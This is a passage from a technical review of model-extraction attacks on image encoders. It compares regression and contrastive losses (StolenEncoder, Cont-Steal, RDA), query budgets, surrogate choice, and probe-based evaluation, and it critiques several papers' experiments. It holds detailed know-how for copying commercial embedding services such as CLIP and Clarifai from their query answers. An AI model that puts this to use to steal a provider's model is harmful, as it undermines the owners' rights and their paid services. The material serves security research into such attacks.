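Experiments have given conflicting results on which loss works better. Liu and colleagues copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the copy on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Accuracy was 79.43% with Euclidean distance, ‖u − h‖, and 61.07% with cosine distance, a gap they attribute to cosine distance ignoring vector length. They also criticised *SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) for using cosine. But *SSLGuard* reports that cosine similarity beat MSE in most of its settings, and that against one victim MSE left accuracy below 50% on every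 task. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also favours cosine, which averaged 72.54% over seven tasks, compared with 61.00% for MSE.

None of these experiments isolates the cause, but scale is a plausible one. The gradient of MSE is 2(u − h)/d, which becomes very small when the victim's embeddings have small entries, so a learning rate that suits one victim may be far too low for another. Cosine distance does not depend on the scale of the victim's embeddings. The gradient of Euclidean distance always has length 1, which may be why Liu and colleagues avoided the problem. A fair comparison of the two losses therefore requires tuning the learning rate for each.

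### What regression converges to

If the surrogate is flexible enough and the queries cover the inputs that matter, the lowest possible loss is zero, and at that loss the surrogate's embedding u(x) equals the victim's embedding h(x) for every such input. Every probe then works equally well on both. Real surrogates fall short because they are too small, train on too few images, or both.

Suppose a surrogate can't distinguish between n images and has to return the same u for all of them. Its total squared error is

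Σᵢ ‖u − hᵢ‖² = n‖u − h̄‖² + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of the victim's n embeddings. The second term doesn't depend on u, so the best output is u = h̄. In general, regression with squared error converges to a conditional mean, the average victim embedding given whatever the surrogate can detect in the input. A surrogate that can't tell wading herons from flying ones returns the average heron. (With cosine distance, the best direction is that of the average after scaling each hᵢ to length 1.)

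A surrogate with limited capacity can't preserve every distinction in the victim's embeddings. Squared error sums the errors in all directions, so each direction counts in proportion to how much the embeddings vary along it. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated entries. The first tracks background brightness and has a variance of 99. The second is +1 for herons and −1 for ducks, in equal numbers, and has a variance of 1. If the surrogate can reproduce only one entry, regression favors brightness, because that leaves 1% of the variance unexplained instead of 99%. A probe trained on the surrogate's output then separates herons from ducks no better than chance, although reproducing the second entry would have allowed perfect separation.

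If the surrogate can keep only k linear combinations of the entries in the victim's embeddings, it minimizes squared error by keeping the k directions of greatest variance, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. These directions may not be the most useful ones for a given task. *BrainDistill* (2026), a paper on compressing models that decode movement from brain signals, tested ways to project a large model's embeddings into a smaller space. A projection chosen for the task kept more task-specific information than PCA or a random projection. An attacker who wants an encoder for tasks not yet chosen can't choose a projection this way. Regression still often works, probably because a good encoder's embeddings vary most along directions that reflect an image's content.

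### How StolenEncoder uses augmentation

An attacker with only a few thousand images faces a more immediate problem: a large network can memorise their embeddings without learning how the victim treats new images. Liu and colleagues designed StolenEncoder to deal with this at no extra query cost. Its first loss term is plain regression over the query set D, where d( , ) is the distance between two vectors, Euclidean by default:

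L₁ = (1/|D|) Σₓ d(h(x), u(x))

The obvious addition is to augment each image, giving A(x), and compare the two encoders on that as well:

L₂′ = (1/|D|) Σₓ d(h(A(x)), u(A(x)))

But the augmentation changes in every epoch, so each epoch requires a new set of answers. With 2,500 images and 100 epochs, the attacker needs 252,500 queries. StolenEncoder instead assumes that the victim gives an image and its augmented view nearly the same embedding, and substitutes the answer it already has:

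L₂ = (1/|D|) Σₓ d(h(x), u(A(x)))

The full loss is L₁ + λL₂, with λ = 20 by default. The attacker queries each image once and trains the surrogate from random starting weights.

Liu and colleagues tested each part of this design on the CIFAR-10 victim, with 2,500 ImageNet images as queries and traffic sign classification as the test task. A classifier built on the victim itself had 80.67% accuracy.

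| How the encoder was trained | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on the same images, without the victim | 0 | 71.40% |
| Regression without augmentation (L₁) | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| StolenEncoder (L₁ + λL₂) | 2,500 | 79.17% |
| Querying the victim for every view (L₁ + λL₂′) | 252,500 | 79.11% |

Plain regression produced a worse encoder than training on the images alone, without the victim. With augmentation, regression scored about eight points above that baseline. The kind of augmentation mattered much less than having some. The 15 combinations of crops, flips, colour shifts and greyscale that the team tried scored between 71.47% and 79.94%. Querying the victim on the augmented views as well took 250,000 extra queries and did not improve the result.

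This method produced the CLIP and Clarifai copies described earlier, as well as a copy of a SimCLR encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet. The queries were STL-10 images, with 64,058 used for Google's encoder, the full set for CLIP and 5,000 for Clarifai. Each cell below gives the victim's accuracy, then the surrogate's.

| Test task | Google's ImageNet encoder | CLIP | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
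| Handwritten digits | 98.18 / 98.70 | 98.66 / 96.56 | 97.39 / 97.04 |
| Clothing | 91.49 / 89.91 | 90.37 / 84.75 | 89.57 / 88.15 |
| House numbers | 72.73 / 78.56 | 70.87 / 71.27 | 67.21 / 68.42 |
| Traffic signs | 75.29 / 76.96 | 80.46 / 74.50 | 61.00 / 58.16 |

These figures come from test classifiers with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, which could use information that a linear probe would miss. For these victims, Liu and colleagues reported no baseline encoder trained on the same images alone, so the table doesn't separate what the surrogates learned from the victims from what they learned from the images.

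In the experiment on Google's encoder, Liu and colleagues took their queries from STL-10 to avoid using the victim's own data source, but Cong and colleagues point out that STL-10's images came from ImageNet. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attackers without access to similar images.

### Does the victim embed augmented views alike?

StolenEncoder's assumption is plausible because contrastive pretraining makes the representations of two views of an image similar. However, it does this at the projection head's output, and the embedding that a service returns retains more information about the properties that augmentations change.

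Wu and colleagues add that the assumption weakens when the query images differ from the victim's training data. They took an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, made 500 augmented crops of each of five images and plotted the embeddings. Some crops were far from the other crops of the same image, or close to crops of another image. A surrogate trained to return the original image's embedding for such a crop is learning the wrong target. They therefore query several views of each image and use the average embedding as the target.

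In support, they showed that the embeddings of 50 views of one image were closer to their average than to the embedding of the original. This is weak evidence, because the average of a set of vectors is the point with the least total squared distance to them, so it would nearly always be closer than the original's embedding.

Their retest of StolenEncoder is more informative. They attacked a CIFAR-10 encoder with 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and evaluated the surrogate with linear probes. It kept 98.76% of the victim's accuracy on handwritten digits but only 63.70% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues had reported 98% on traffic signs. On harder tasks, the surrogate kept 44.58% when classifying 200 bird species and 40.04% when classifying 101 kinds of food. Plain regression without augmentation, which Sha and colleagues call the conventional attack, kept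 20.34% on traffic signs.

The retest used a different test classifier, a smaller surrogate and different query images, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the assumption about views. Liu and colleagues' comparison is a more direct test, and there the approximation did not make the surrogate worse, even though the victim had trained on CIFAR-10 and the queries came from ImageNet. But it covered only one victim and one task. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, averaging ten views raised the surrogate from 94.27% to 101.60% of the victim's accuracy on traffic signs and from 83.84% to 85.85% on CIFAR-10. That took ten times as many queries and a partly contrastive loss. Better targets seem to help, but the lack of augmentation in plain regression hurt the surrogate far more than StolenEncoder's approximation did.

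### Choosing the surrogate

A deeper surrogate usually makes a better copy. Cong and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, using 50,000 STL-10 images. The victim scored 78.3% on STL-10 and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 surrogate scored 72.8% and 65.7%, and a ResNet-50 surrogate scored 75.9% and 69.7%. A larger surrogate adds little to the total cost, which they estimated for another victim at $58.16 with a ResNet-18 and $72.49 with a ResNet-101. Queries accounted for about $50 of each total.

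A ResNet-18 returns 512 numbers and a ResNet-50 returns 2,048, so neither MSE nor cosine distance can compare their embeddings directly. Cong and colleagues added a linear layer that turns the surrogate's embedding u into Mu + m, which has 2,048 entries, and compared that with the victim's embedding h. *KDFP* (2026), a study of distilling large language models, tried several ways of handling such a mismatch and found that a trained linear map from the smaller space to the larger one worked best. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) avoids the problem by training the smaller model to match the larger one's similarity scores between items, which can be compared whatever the lengths of the embeddings.

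The added layer can't restore lost dimensions, because its outputs vary in at most 512 directions. If the victim's embeddings vary in more, the loss can't reach zero, and squared error favours the directions with the most variance. The layer is unnecessary for testing, because a linear probe on its output is equivalent to a linear probe on u. This doesn't hold for a non-linear layer, such as the small two-layer network that *OlmoEarth v1.3* (2026) uses to expand 128-number embeddings to 768 before computing cosine similarity. A linear probe on u may miss information that such a network can extract.

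*BESA* (2025) describes the standard attack as starting with an untrained or pretrained surrogate. If the surrogate is pretrained, a tester again needs its scores from before the first query as a baseline. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports such a baseline for a Turkish text encoder that its developers pretrained before distilling a larger model into it. The encoder's score on search tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.59 (out of 1), so most of the final score came after distillation began.

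### Signs of failure

A low training loss with poor probe accuracy has two common causes, which a tester can tell apart by measuring the loss on extra queried images held out of training. If that loss is much higher than the training loss, the surrogate has memorised its targets and needs augmentation or more queries. If both losses are low, the surrogate has probably missed low-variance directions that the task depends on, like the heron–duck entry in the earlier example.

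Whether an MSE is low depends on the victim. A surrogate that ignores its input and always returns the victim's average embedding has an MSE equal to the average variance of the embedding's entries, so MSE is best read as a fraction of that variance. Cosine similarity can be even more misleading. *MoganBert-TR* reports a similarity of 0.98 between embeddings before distillation, which means they all pointed in nearly the same direction. If a victim's embeddings were that similar to one another on average, a surrogate that returned one fixed vector for every input could score about 0.99, the square root of 0.98.

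Another warning sign is a surrogate that performs well only on the query set's own task. When Cong and colleagues queried one victim with STL-10 images, the surrogate reached 94.6% on STL-10 and 76.9% on CIFAR-10. When they used CIFAR-10 images, it reached 79.9% on STL-10, almost 15 points lower, and 81.4% on CIFAR-10. A tester who evaluated the surrogate only on the query set's own task would have missed this weakness.

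Dziedzic and colleagues found a more extreme case when they attacked an ImageNet encoder with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and MSE. The surrogate scored 75.7% on CIFAR-10 but 27.3% on STL-10, where the victim scored 94.9%. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain mostly the same kinds of object, so the surrogate seems to have learned little beyond how the victim treats CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. But the choice of queries may not fully explain the low score. With ImageNet queries, which suit this victim better, the MSE surrogate scored 49.5% on STL-10 after 50,000 queries, 27.1% after 100,000 and 47.8% after 200,000. More data of the same kind shouldn't nearly halve the accuracy and then restore it, so the training or the probing was probably unstable. A tester who sees one very low score should repeat the training and probing before attributing it to the query set.

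## Training a surrogate contrastively against embeddings

Contrastive training uses the same victim embeddings as regression, but also compares each surrogate embedding with the victim's embeddings of the other images in the batch.

### InfoNCE against the victim's embeddings

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE. SimCLR's loss is a version of it that compares an encoder's outputs with one another. In extraction, the comparison vectors come from the victim. For image i in a batch of N, with surrogate embedding uᵢ and victim embedding hᵢ, the loss is

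ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, hᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, hₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all N images, including i. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with N classes, which has to pick out the victim embedding that belongs to the same image as uᵢ. Random guessing gives a loss of log N.

Splitting the logarithm gives two terms:

ℓ(i) = −sim(uᵢ, hᵢ)/τ + log Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, hₖ)/τ)

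Minimising the first term alone is regression with cosine distance. The second term pushes uᵢ away from the other images' embeddings.

Suppose a batch contains photographs of a heron, an egret and a truck, and the temperature is 0.1. The surrogate's embedding of the heron has a similarity of 0.9 to the victim's embedding of the heron, 0.8 to its embedding of the egret, and 0.1 to its embedding of the truck. Dividing by the temperature gives 9, 8 and 1, whose exponentials are about 8,103, 2,981 and 2.7. The heron's share of the total is 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Lowering the egret similarity to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.02, while lowering only the truck similarity to −1 leaves it at 0.31.

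Near negatives dominate because the push away from each negative is proportional to its share of the total, which is 0.27 for the egret and 0.0002 for the truck. A higher temperature evens out the pushes. At τ = 1, the shares would be 0.38 and 0.19.

The pull towards the right answer also depends on these shares, and it fades once the surrogate can tell the images in a batch apart. When the egret's similarity is 0.5, the heron's share is 0.98 and little pull remains, even though the surrogate's embedding has a similarity of only 0.9 to its target. Cosine regression would keep raising that similarity towards 1.

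### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton proposed the soft nearest neighbour loss in 2019 for labelled data. It uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity and allows several positives. For a vector vᵢ with label yᵢ, it is

−log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖vᵢ − vₖ‖²/T) ]

The sum in the numerator covers the other vectors with the same label, and the sum in the denominator covers all the other vectors. Extraction needs no labels, because the victim's and surrogate's embeddings of the same image can be treated as a class of two. If all the vectors have length 1 and both losses use the same comparison vectors, this loss equals InfoNCE with τ = T/2. The two losses differ when the victim's embeddings vary in length.

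Dziedzic and colleagues tested the soft nearest neighbour loss and InfoNCE with 9,000 queries, and neither was better overall. When the victim was trained on CIFAR-10, the soft nearest neighbour loss gave more accurate linear probes on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but InfoNCE gave a more accurate one on SVHN. When the victim was trained on SVHN, InfoNCE gave more accurate probes on all three tasks, by 5.8 to 7.9 points.

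### Does the attacker need the projection head?

An attacker could try to rebuild SimCLR's projection head, whose outputs an embedding service doesn't return. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a procedure in which the attacker queries the victim with two augmented views of each image and trains a small network so that its outputs for the two embeddings agree. The attacker then trains the surrogate on that network's outputs. For comparison, the researchers also gave the attacker the real head's outputs.

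| Surrogate's training target | Loss | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned embeddings | Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Returned embeddings | InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Outputs of a rebuilt head | SimSiam method, to rebuild the head | 59.9% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| Outputs of the real head | InfoNCE | 75.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

(The victim itself scored 79.0%, 67.9% and 65.1%. SimSiam is a training method that uses positive pairs only.)

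Dziedzic and colleagues leave the second row out of their comparison of the three routes, so the loss changes along with the target. The two InfoNCE rows give a cleaner test because they use the same loss. Between them, access to the real head raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This makes sense because the head computes its output from the embedding, so the output can't contain any information that the embedding lacks.

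The poor result for the rebuilt head is harder to interpret. The team reports that rebuilding the head helped surrogates trained with InfoNCE and hurt those trained with MSE, but gives figures only for the SimSiam version. Even the real head added almost nothing under InfoNCE, so a rebuilt one seems unlikely to help much in this setting.

### An exact copy need not minimise the loss

Regression loss is zero when the surrogate reproduces the victim's embeddings exactly, but an exact copy may not minimize the InfoNCE loss. The InfoNCE claim is derived from the formula, not from experiments.

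Scale all embeddings to length 1, so that sim(u, h) = u·h, and let qₖ be image k's share of the total in the denominator. A gradient step moves uᵢ in the direction

(1/τ) Σₖ qₖ (hᵢ − hₖ)

Each negative therefore moves uᵢ towards hᵢ and away from hₖ. Now suppose that the surrogate is already an exact copy, so uᵢ = hᵢ. A vector of fixed length can only turn, and only the part of the step at right angles to hᵢ turns it. That part is

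−(1/τ) Σₖ qₖ hₖ⊥

where the sum covers the negatives and hₖ⊥ is the part of hₖ at right angles to hᵢ. The sum is zero only if the negatives balance around hᵢ. If more of them lie on one side, training turns uᵢ away from them, and so away from the victim's embedding.

For example, suppose a batch contains two images, a heron that the victim embeds at (1, 0) and an egret that it embeds at (0.8, 0.6). These embeddings have a similarity of 0.8. With τ = 0.1, a surrogate that copies them exactly has a loss of 0.13 on each image. The lowest possible loss is 0.002, which the surrogate reaches by embedding the heron at about (0.32, −0.95) and the egret at about (−0.32, 0.95). These two embeddings point in opposite directions, although the victim's are 37° apart, and each has a similarity of only 0.32 to the victim's embedding of the same image.

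Real batches contain many negatives, and their pushes partly cancel, so the shift should usually be much smaller. It should be smallest when the victim's embeddings are evenly spread and largest when they form clusters. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) describes the same tendency in ordinary contrastive training, where minimising InfoNCE concentrates each input's embedding near one point while spreading the embeddings overall across the available space.

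Whether the shift matters depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a customer of the victim has a classifier that labels an image a wading bird if the first entry of its embedding is above 0.5. The classifier labels the heron and the egret as wading birds from the victim's embeddings, but not from the surrogate's. This loss of fidelity matters to an attacker who wants a drop-in replacement or a close model of the victim's behaviour. If the attacker just wants a useful encoder, they can train a new probe on the surrogate's embeddings, and it may work just as well.

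The extra spread may help with new tasks. Unlike squared error, InfoNCE can give substantial weight to a low-variance direction that separates close neighbours, because close neighbours produce most of the loss. But the loss also treats two photographs of herons as negatives, so the surrogate uses some of its capacity to tell them apart.

The usual agreement score may not reflect the loss of fidelity. Sha and colleagues compute it by training one linear layer on the victim's embeddings and another on the surrogate's, then comparing the two classifiers' predictions. The second layer can compensate for any linear distortion in the surrogate's embeddings. Applying the first layer to the surrogate's embeddings would test more strictly whether they match the victim's.

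### The mutual-information argument

Distillation researchers developed a theory for this kind of training before anyone applied it to extraction. The standard reference is *Contrastive Representation Distillation* by Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), who trained a small student network on a large teacher's representations. *Feature Distillation With Guided Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) explains that this approach uses k mismatched pairs for each matched pair (the two networks' representations of the same input) and maximises a lower bound on mutual information.

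Mutual information, I(U; H), measures how much knowing the surrogate's embedding reduces uncertainty about the victim's. *CLIP-RD* (2026), which applies the idea to distilling CLIP, gives the bound for InfoNCE:

I(U; H) ≥ log N − L

Here L is the expected loss, so reducing it raises the lower bound. If the three-image batch above were typical, the bound would be log 3 − 0.31 = 0.79 nats, or about 1.1 bits. However good the surrogate is, the bound can't exceed log N, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128 images.

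High mutual information between the victim's and surrogate's embeddings doesn't imply a faithful copy, because mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the surrogate's embeddings. If the transformation is non-linear, a linear probe could do badly on the surrogate's embeddings even though they contain all the information in the victim's. The review *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) cites experiments by Tschannen and colleagues as evidence that mutual information alone can't explain why contrastive losses work. The theory explains why training preserves distinctions between images, but a tester still has to measure whether a probe can use them.

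The log N cap is one reason to use many negatives. *Estimating and Maximizing Mutual Information for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) notes that InfoNCE needs a large number of them, and Tian, Krishnan and Isola kept a large memory buffer to supply them. An attacker can reuse every stored answer as a negative in later batches without querying the victim again, because the victim doesn't change during training.

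### Softer targets and newer distillation methods

InfoNCE's target puts all the probability on one embedding, even if the victim embeds an egret very close to the heron. *SEED* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaced this target with one that spreads the probability over many embeddings. It used a queue of 65,536 teacher embeddings, plus the teacher's embedding of the current image. The target is a softmax over the similarities between the teacher's embedding of the image and each of these vectors. The student is trained to match that distribution using the similarities between its own embedding of the image and the same vectors, so it learns to embed the egret close to the heron if the teacher does.

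When teacher and student use the same temperature, an exact copy reproduces the target distribution and so minimises the loss. This removes the problem with InfoNCE, but Fang and colleagues' default temperatures, 0.01 for the teacher and 0.2 for the student, largely bring it back. At 0.01, an egret with a similarity of 0.8 gets about two billionths of the heron's weight, and one with a similarity of 0.98 gets 14%. As they point out, the loss turns into InfoNCE as the teacher's temperature approaches zero. *Relational Representation Distillation* (2024) uses a similar target, and its loss also becomes InfoNCE in that limit. Its results improved with the number of stored embeddings up to about 16,000 and then levelled off.

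In Fang and colleagues' experiments, EfficientNet-B0, a small network, had a linear-probe accuracy of 42.2% on ImageNet after ordinary contrastive training. Distillation from a ResNet-50 with 67.4% accuracy raised that to 61.3%. A black-box attacker couldn't easily repeat this, because it would take about 260 million queries. The teacher embedded a fresh augmented view of each of about 1.3 million images in every one of 200 epochs.

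Recent distillation methods differ in how much access to the teacher they need. *CLIP-RD* computes InfoNCE in both directions, matching student embeddings to teacher embeddings and the reverse, for both images and text. An attacker could do the same with an interface that returns image and text embeddings. *Complementary Relation Contrastive Distillation* (2021) contrasts relations between pairs of images, using small trained networks to compute each relation from the two images' features. *Contrastive Representation Distillation via Multi-Scale Feature Decoupling* (2025) avoids the memory buffer by splitting the networks' internal feature maps at several scales and drawing more pairs from each batch. Embedding services don't return those feature maps, so gains from this method don't carry over to black-box extraction.

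### Cont-Steal

Sha and colleagues' method, Cont-Steal, appeared in 2022 and, in its peer-reviewed form, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. For each image in a batch, the attacker makes two augmented views, each with two random operations. One view goes to the victim, which returns hᵢ, and the other goes to the surrogate, which produces uᵢ. The loss is

ℓ(i) = −log [ A / (B + C) ]

A = exp(sim(uᵢ, hᵢ)/τ)

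B = Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, hₖ)/τ), over all N images

C = Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ), over all images except i

A rewards similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same image. B compares the surrogate's embedding with all the victim's embeddings in the batch, so A/B alone would be plain InfoNCE. C, the new term, adds the surrogate's own embeddings of other images as negatives. In the default batch of 128, each image has 127 negatives from the victim and 127 from the surrogate. The surrogate's negatives require no queries to the victim, but the method still needs many queries because it sends the victim a new view of every image in every epoch.

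C also adds to the pressure pushing the surrogate away from an exact copy of the victim. If the surrogate matched the victim perfectly and the two views of each image had the same embedding, every near neighbour would appear twice in the denominator, once in B and once in C.

Sha and colleagues say they added C because SimCLR's developers had found that more negatives help, and because the additional embeddings serve as "anchors" that better locate each embedding in the space. Their test of batch sizes doesn't support the first reason, since agreement with the victim was 0.827 with batches of 16 images and 0.775 with batches of 256, which have 17 times as many negatives. The test isn't conclusive, though, because they kept the learning rate constant, and larger batches mean fewer training steps per epoch.

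The main evidence for C is an ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure that part's contribution. The victim was an encoder trained with BYOL, another self-supervised method.

| Query images | Agreement, full loss | Agreement, one term removed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.242 |
| STL-10 | 0.817 | 0.314 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.647 | 0.215 |
| SVHN | 0.655 | 0.176 |

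The paper contradicts itself about which term the researchers removed. According to the text, it was C, the surrogate's own negatives. According to the table's row labels, it was B, the comparison with the victim's embeddings. (The text and the caption also disagree about whether the victim had trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10.)

If Sha and colleagues removed C, the remaining loss was plain InfoNCE. Elsewhere in their paper, plain InfoNCE reached an agreement of 0.806 with STL-10 queries against an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, close to Cont-Steal's 0.829. The victims may differ, but it is hard to see why the same loss would score 0.806 in one experiment and 0.314 in the other. The row labels fit better with the InfoNCE result. If they are right, however, the lesson is reversed, and the essential negatives are the victim's embeddings of other images. Even then, scores not far above the 0.1 expected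 from guessing among ten classes suggest that training failed for some other reason.

The small gap between 0.806 and 0.829 is therefore a better guide to C's value. The paper reports agreements of both 0.812 and 0.832 for what appears to be the same Cont-Steal setup, so a difference of two points could be run-to-run variation. Cont-Steal also uses augmentation, which Sha and colleagues list as a difference from the InfoNCE attack, so C may not account for the whole gap.

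The choice of surrogate network mattered little. When the victim was a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR and the queries came from CIFAR-10, agreement ranged from 0.815 with a MobileNetV2 surrogate, a small network designed for phones, to 0.844 with a ResNet-50.

### RDA and its fixed targets

RDA ("refine, discriminate, align"), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023 and revised in 2024, avoids repeated queries by fixing each image's target before training. The attacker queries the victim with ten augmented crops of the image and stores the average of their embeddings, pᵢ. In each epoch, the surrogate embeds five new crops of the image, and the attacker compares each embedding with pᵢ.

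The loss has two parts. For a single crop with surrogate embedding uᵢ, the discriminating loss is

L_D = −log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ ( exp(sim(uᵢ, pₖ)/τ) + exp(sim(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ) ) ]

where the sum covers every image except i. It follows Cont-Steal in using negatives from both models, but the denominator leaves out the positive pair. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this omission, which has a considerable effect. InfoNCE can't fall below zero, and its gradient fades once the surrogate can tell the images apart. Without the positive pair in the denominator, neither limit applies. In the heron example, leaving out the surrogate's own negatives for simplicity, lowering the egret similarity from 0.8 to 0.5 takes InfoNCE from 0.31 to 0.02, so almost nothing remains to gain. The same change takes L_D from −1.00 to −3.98, and lowering the similarity further would keep reducing it. The pressure to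 spread the embeddings out never fades.

The aligning loss works in the other direction:

L_A = log ‖uᵢ − pᵢ‖² − log aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the cosine similarity between uᵢ and pᵢ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues describe the two terms as matching the target's length and angle. The logarithm makes the loss more sensitive to error when the error is small. Increasing the squared error from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 to the loss, while increasing it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12. As uᵢ approaches pᵢ, the first logarithm falls without limit, whereas L_D has a minimum. In principle, the sum of the two losses therefore favours an exact match, but with the averaged targets rather than the victim's embeddings of the original images. A small surrogate may never get close enough for this to matter.

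Wu and colleagues tested each part by varying the loss in their Tiny ImageNet attack on the CIFAR-10 encoder and training linear probes for seven tasks.

| Loss | Traffic signs | House numbers | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 58.82% | 68.88% | 69.43% |
| L_D alone | 65.77% | 71.15% | 72.23% |
| L_A alone | 55.96% | 76.70% | 72.55% |
| L_D + L_A | 62.75% | 73.74% | 73.28% |

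The combination has the best average, but only because of the traffic sign task. On the other six tasks, it averages 75.0%, compared with 75.3% for L_A alone and 75.4% for plain cosine distance. The discriminating loss seems to help with a task unlike both the victim's training data and the query images, but to make results slightly worse on the other tasks.

Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that L_A fits the surrogate more closely to the query images, which hurts performance on traffic signs and helps on tasks that resemble those images. They count house numbers as such a task, but the comparison is strained because Tiny ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of animals and objects. With only one task harmed and one helped, the data can't separate this explanation from others.

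Two further ablations make the case for the aligning loss less clear. On four of the tasks, L_D alone averages 63.9%. Adding only the length term lowers the average to 61.8%, and adding only the angle term lowers it to 63.0%, but adding both raises it to 65.0%. It is odd that the terms help together when each hurts alone, and differences of this size may partly reflect variation between runs.

The other ablation tested the logarithms, and the researchers averaged its results over three runs. Over four tasks, accuracy averaged 67.5% with logarithms and 65.6% with the plain squared error and cosine similarity. They also tried exponentials, which penalise changes in large errors most heavily, the opposite of what they recommend. By their reasoning, this version should have come last, but it averaged 66.3% and beat the plain version on three of the four tasks. The logarithms may help for a different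 reason, such as how they balance L_A and L_D.

The attack on CLIP offers some support for the derivation about exact copies. Wu and colleagues weighted the two losses equally for the other victims, but for CLIP they weighted L_A 20 times as heavily as L_D. They plotted the embeddings and found that CLIP's were less evenly distributed than those of an encoder trained on ImageNet. They reasoned that a strong discriminating loss would spread the surrogate's embeddings out until they no longer matched CLIP's.

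## Testing a surrogate with linear probes and controls

To test a surrogate with a linear probe, a tester:

1. chooses a task whose labelled images come in two parts, a training set and a test set;
2. freezes the encoder and stores its embedding of every image;
3. trains one linear layer, which computes class scores Ph + c from an embedding h, on the training set alone;
4. counts the share of test images that the layer classifies correctly;
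5. repeats steps 2 to 4 with the victim's embeddings of the same images.

In step 3 the tester also has to choose a learning rate and a number of epochs, using held-out training images. Dziedzic and colleagues tuned these settings on the victim and kept them for the surrogates. This can put a surrogate at a disadvantage if its embeddings are on a different scale. With plain gradient descent, each step changes P in proportion to h, so the scores change in proportion to ‖h‖². Halving the length of every embedding therefore makes the probe learn a quarter as fast. Cosine and contrastive losses don't fix the scale of the surrogate's embeddings, so a surrogate may do poorly on the test only because its probe stopped training too early. Tuning the probe separately for each encoder, or rescaling every embedding entry to the same variance, avoids the problem.

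Step 5 can take more queries than the extraction. In their attack on Clarifai, Liu and colleagues needed 5,000 queries to copy the encoder and 291,128 to embed the images of their four test tasks. A tester has to keep the embeddings from step 5 out of the surrogate's training data, because training on the victim's embeddings of test images gives the surrogate an unfair advantage.

### Other ways to test an encoder

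A nearest-neighbour test classifies a test image by a vote among the labels of the k training images with the closest embeddings. It involves no training, so it takes little compute and can be run many times. Wu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 after each of 100 epochs and kept the surrogate from the best epoch. This favours surrogates that do well on CIFAR-10, one of the seven tasks on which they report results.

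Nearest neighbours depend on the scale of each direction in the embedding. If lighting affects many entries strongly and the species of bird affects one entry weakly, the nearest neighbours of a heron photograph will be photographs with similar lighting. A linear probe can separate the species by giving that one entry a large weight. An encoder can therefore have a poor nearest-neighbour score even when its embeddings contain all the information the task needs.

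Full fine-tuning trains the encoder's weights on the new task, along with the linear layer. Many users would do this in practice, but with plenty of labelled images it can repair a bad encoder, so a good surrogate and a poor one may score similarly. The result is more informative when the labelled set is small and the tester also trains the same network from random weights for comparison.

Zero-shot tests apply to encoders like CLIP, which embed text as well as images. The tester embeds a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a heron", and assigns each image to the class with the most similar caption, so no labelled images are needed. To test a copy of the image encoder, the tester compares its embeddings with the victim's caption embeddings, so the copy has to put each image close to where the victim puts it. Applying the same rotation to all the copy's embeddings would ruin this score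 without changing its nearest neighbours or the accuracy a linear probe can reach. Zero-shot accuracy is therefore a strict test of fidelity, but a copy that fails it may still be a useful encoder.

### Accuracy, ratio and agreement

Extraction papers report up to three numbers for a task. The first is the surrogate's raw accuracy, s. The second is the ratio s/v, where v is the victim's accuracy on the same task. The third is agreement, g, the share of test images on which the surrogate's and victim's classifiers give the same answer.

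The ratio depends as much on the victim as on the surrogate. Liu et al. and Wu et al. each trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, copied it, and tested the copy on SVHN, the house-number dataset. The copies scored 77.04% and 73.74%, only 3.3 points apart. But the ratios were 129% and 100%, because Liu et al.'s victim scored 59.63% and Wu et al.'s scored 73.78%. Dziedzic et al. trained a victim with the same method on the same images, and it scored 65.1%. Ratios from different papers are comparable only if the victims and test classifiers are the same.

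The ratio is also above zero for a surrogate that only guesses. If the victim has 80% accuracy, random guessing gives a ratio of 12.5% on a task with ten equally common classes and 62.5% on a task with two.

Agreement with the victim can differ widely between surrogates with the same accuracy. One classifier can be right and the other wrong only on inputs where they disagree, so the surrogate's accuracy s and the victim's accuracy v differ by at most 1 − g, where g is their rate of agreement. They must agree wherever both are right, so g is at least s + v − 1. If both score 80%, their agreement can be anything from 60% to 100%, while the ratio of their accuracies is 100%.

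Sha and colleagues found accuracy and agreement to be closely related in their experiments, and fitted the line

accuracy = 0.940 × agreement

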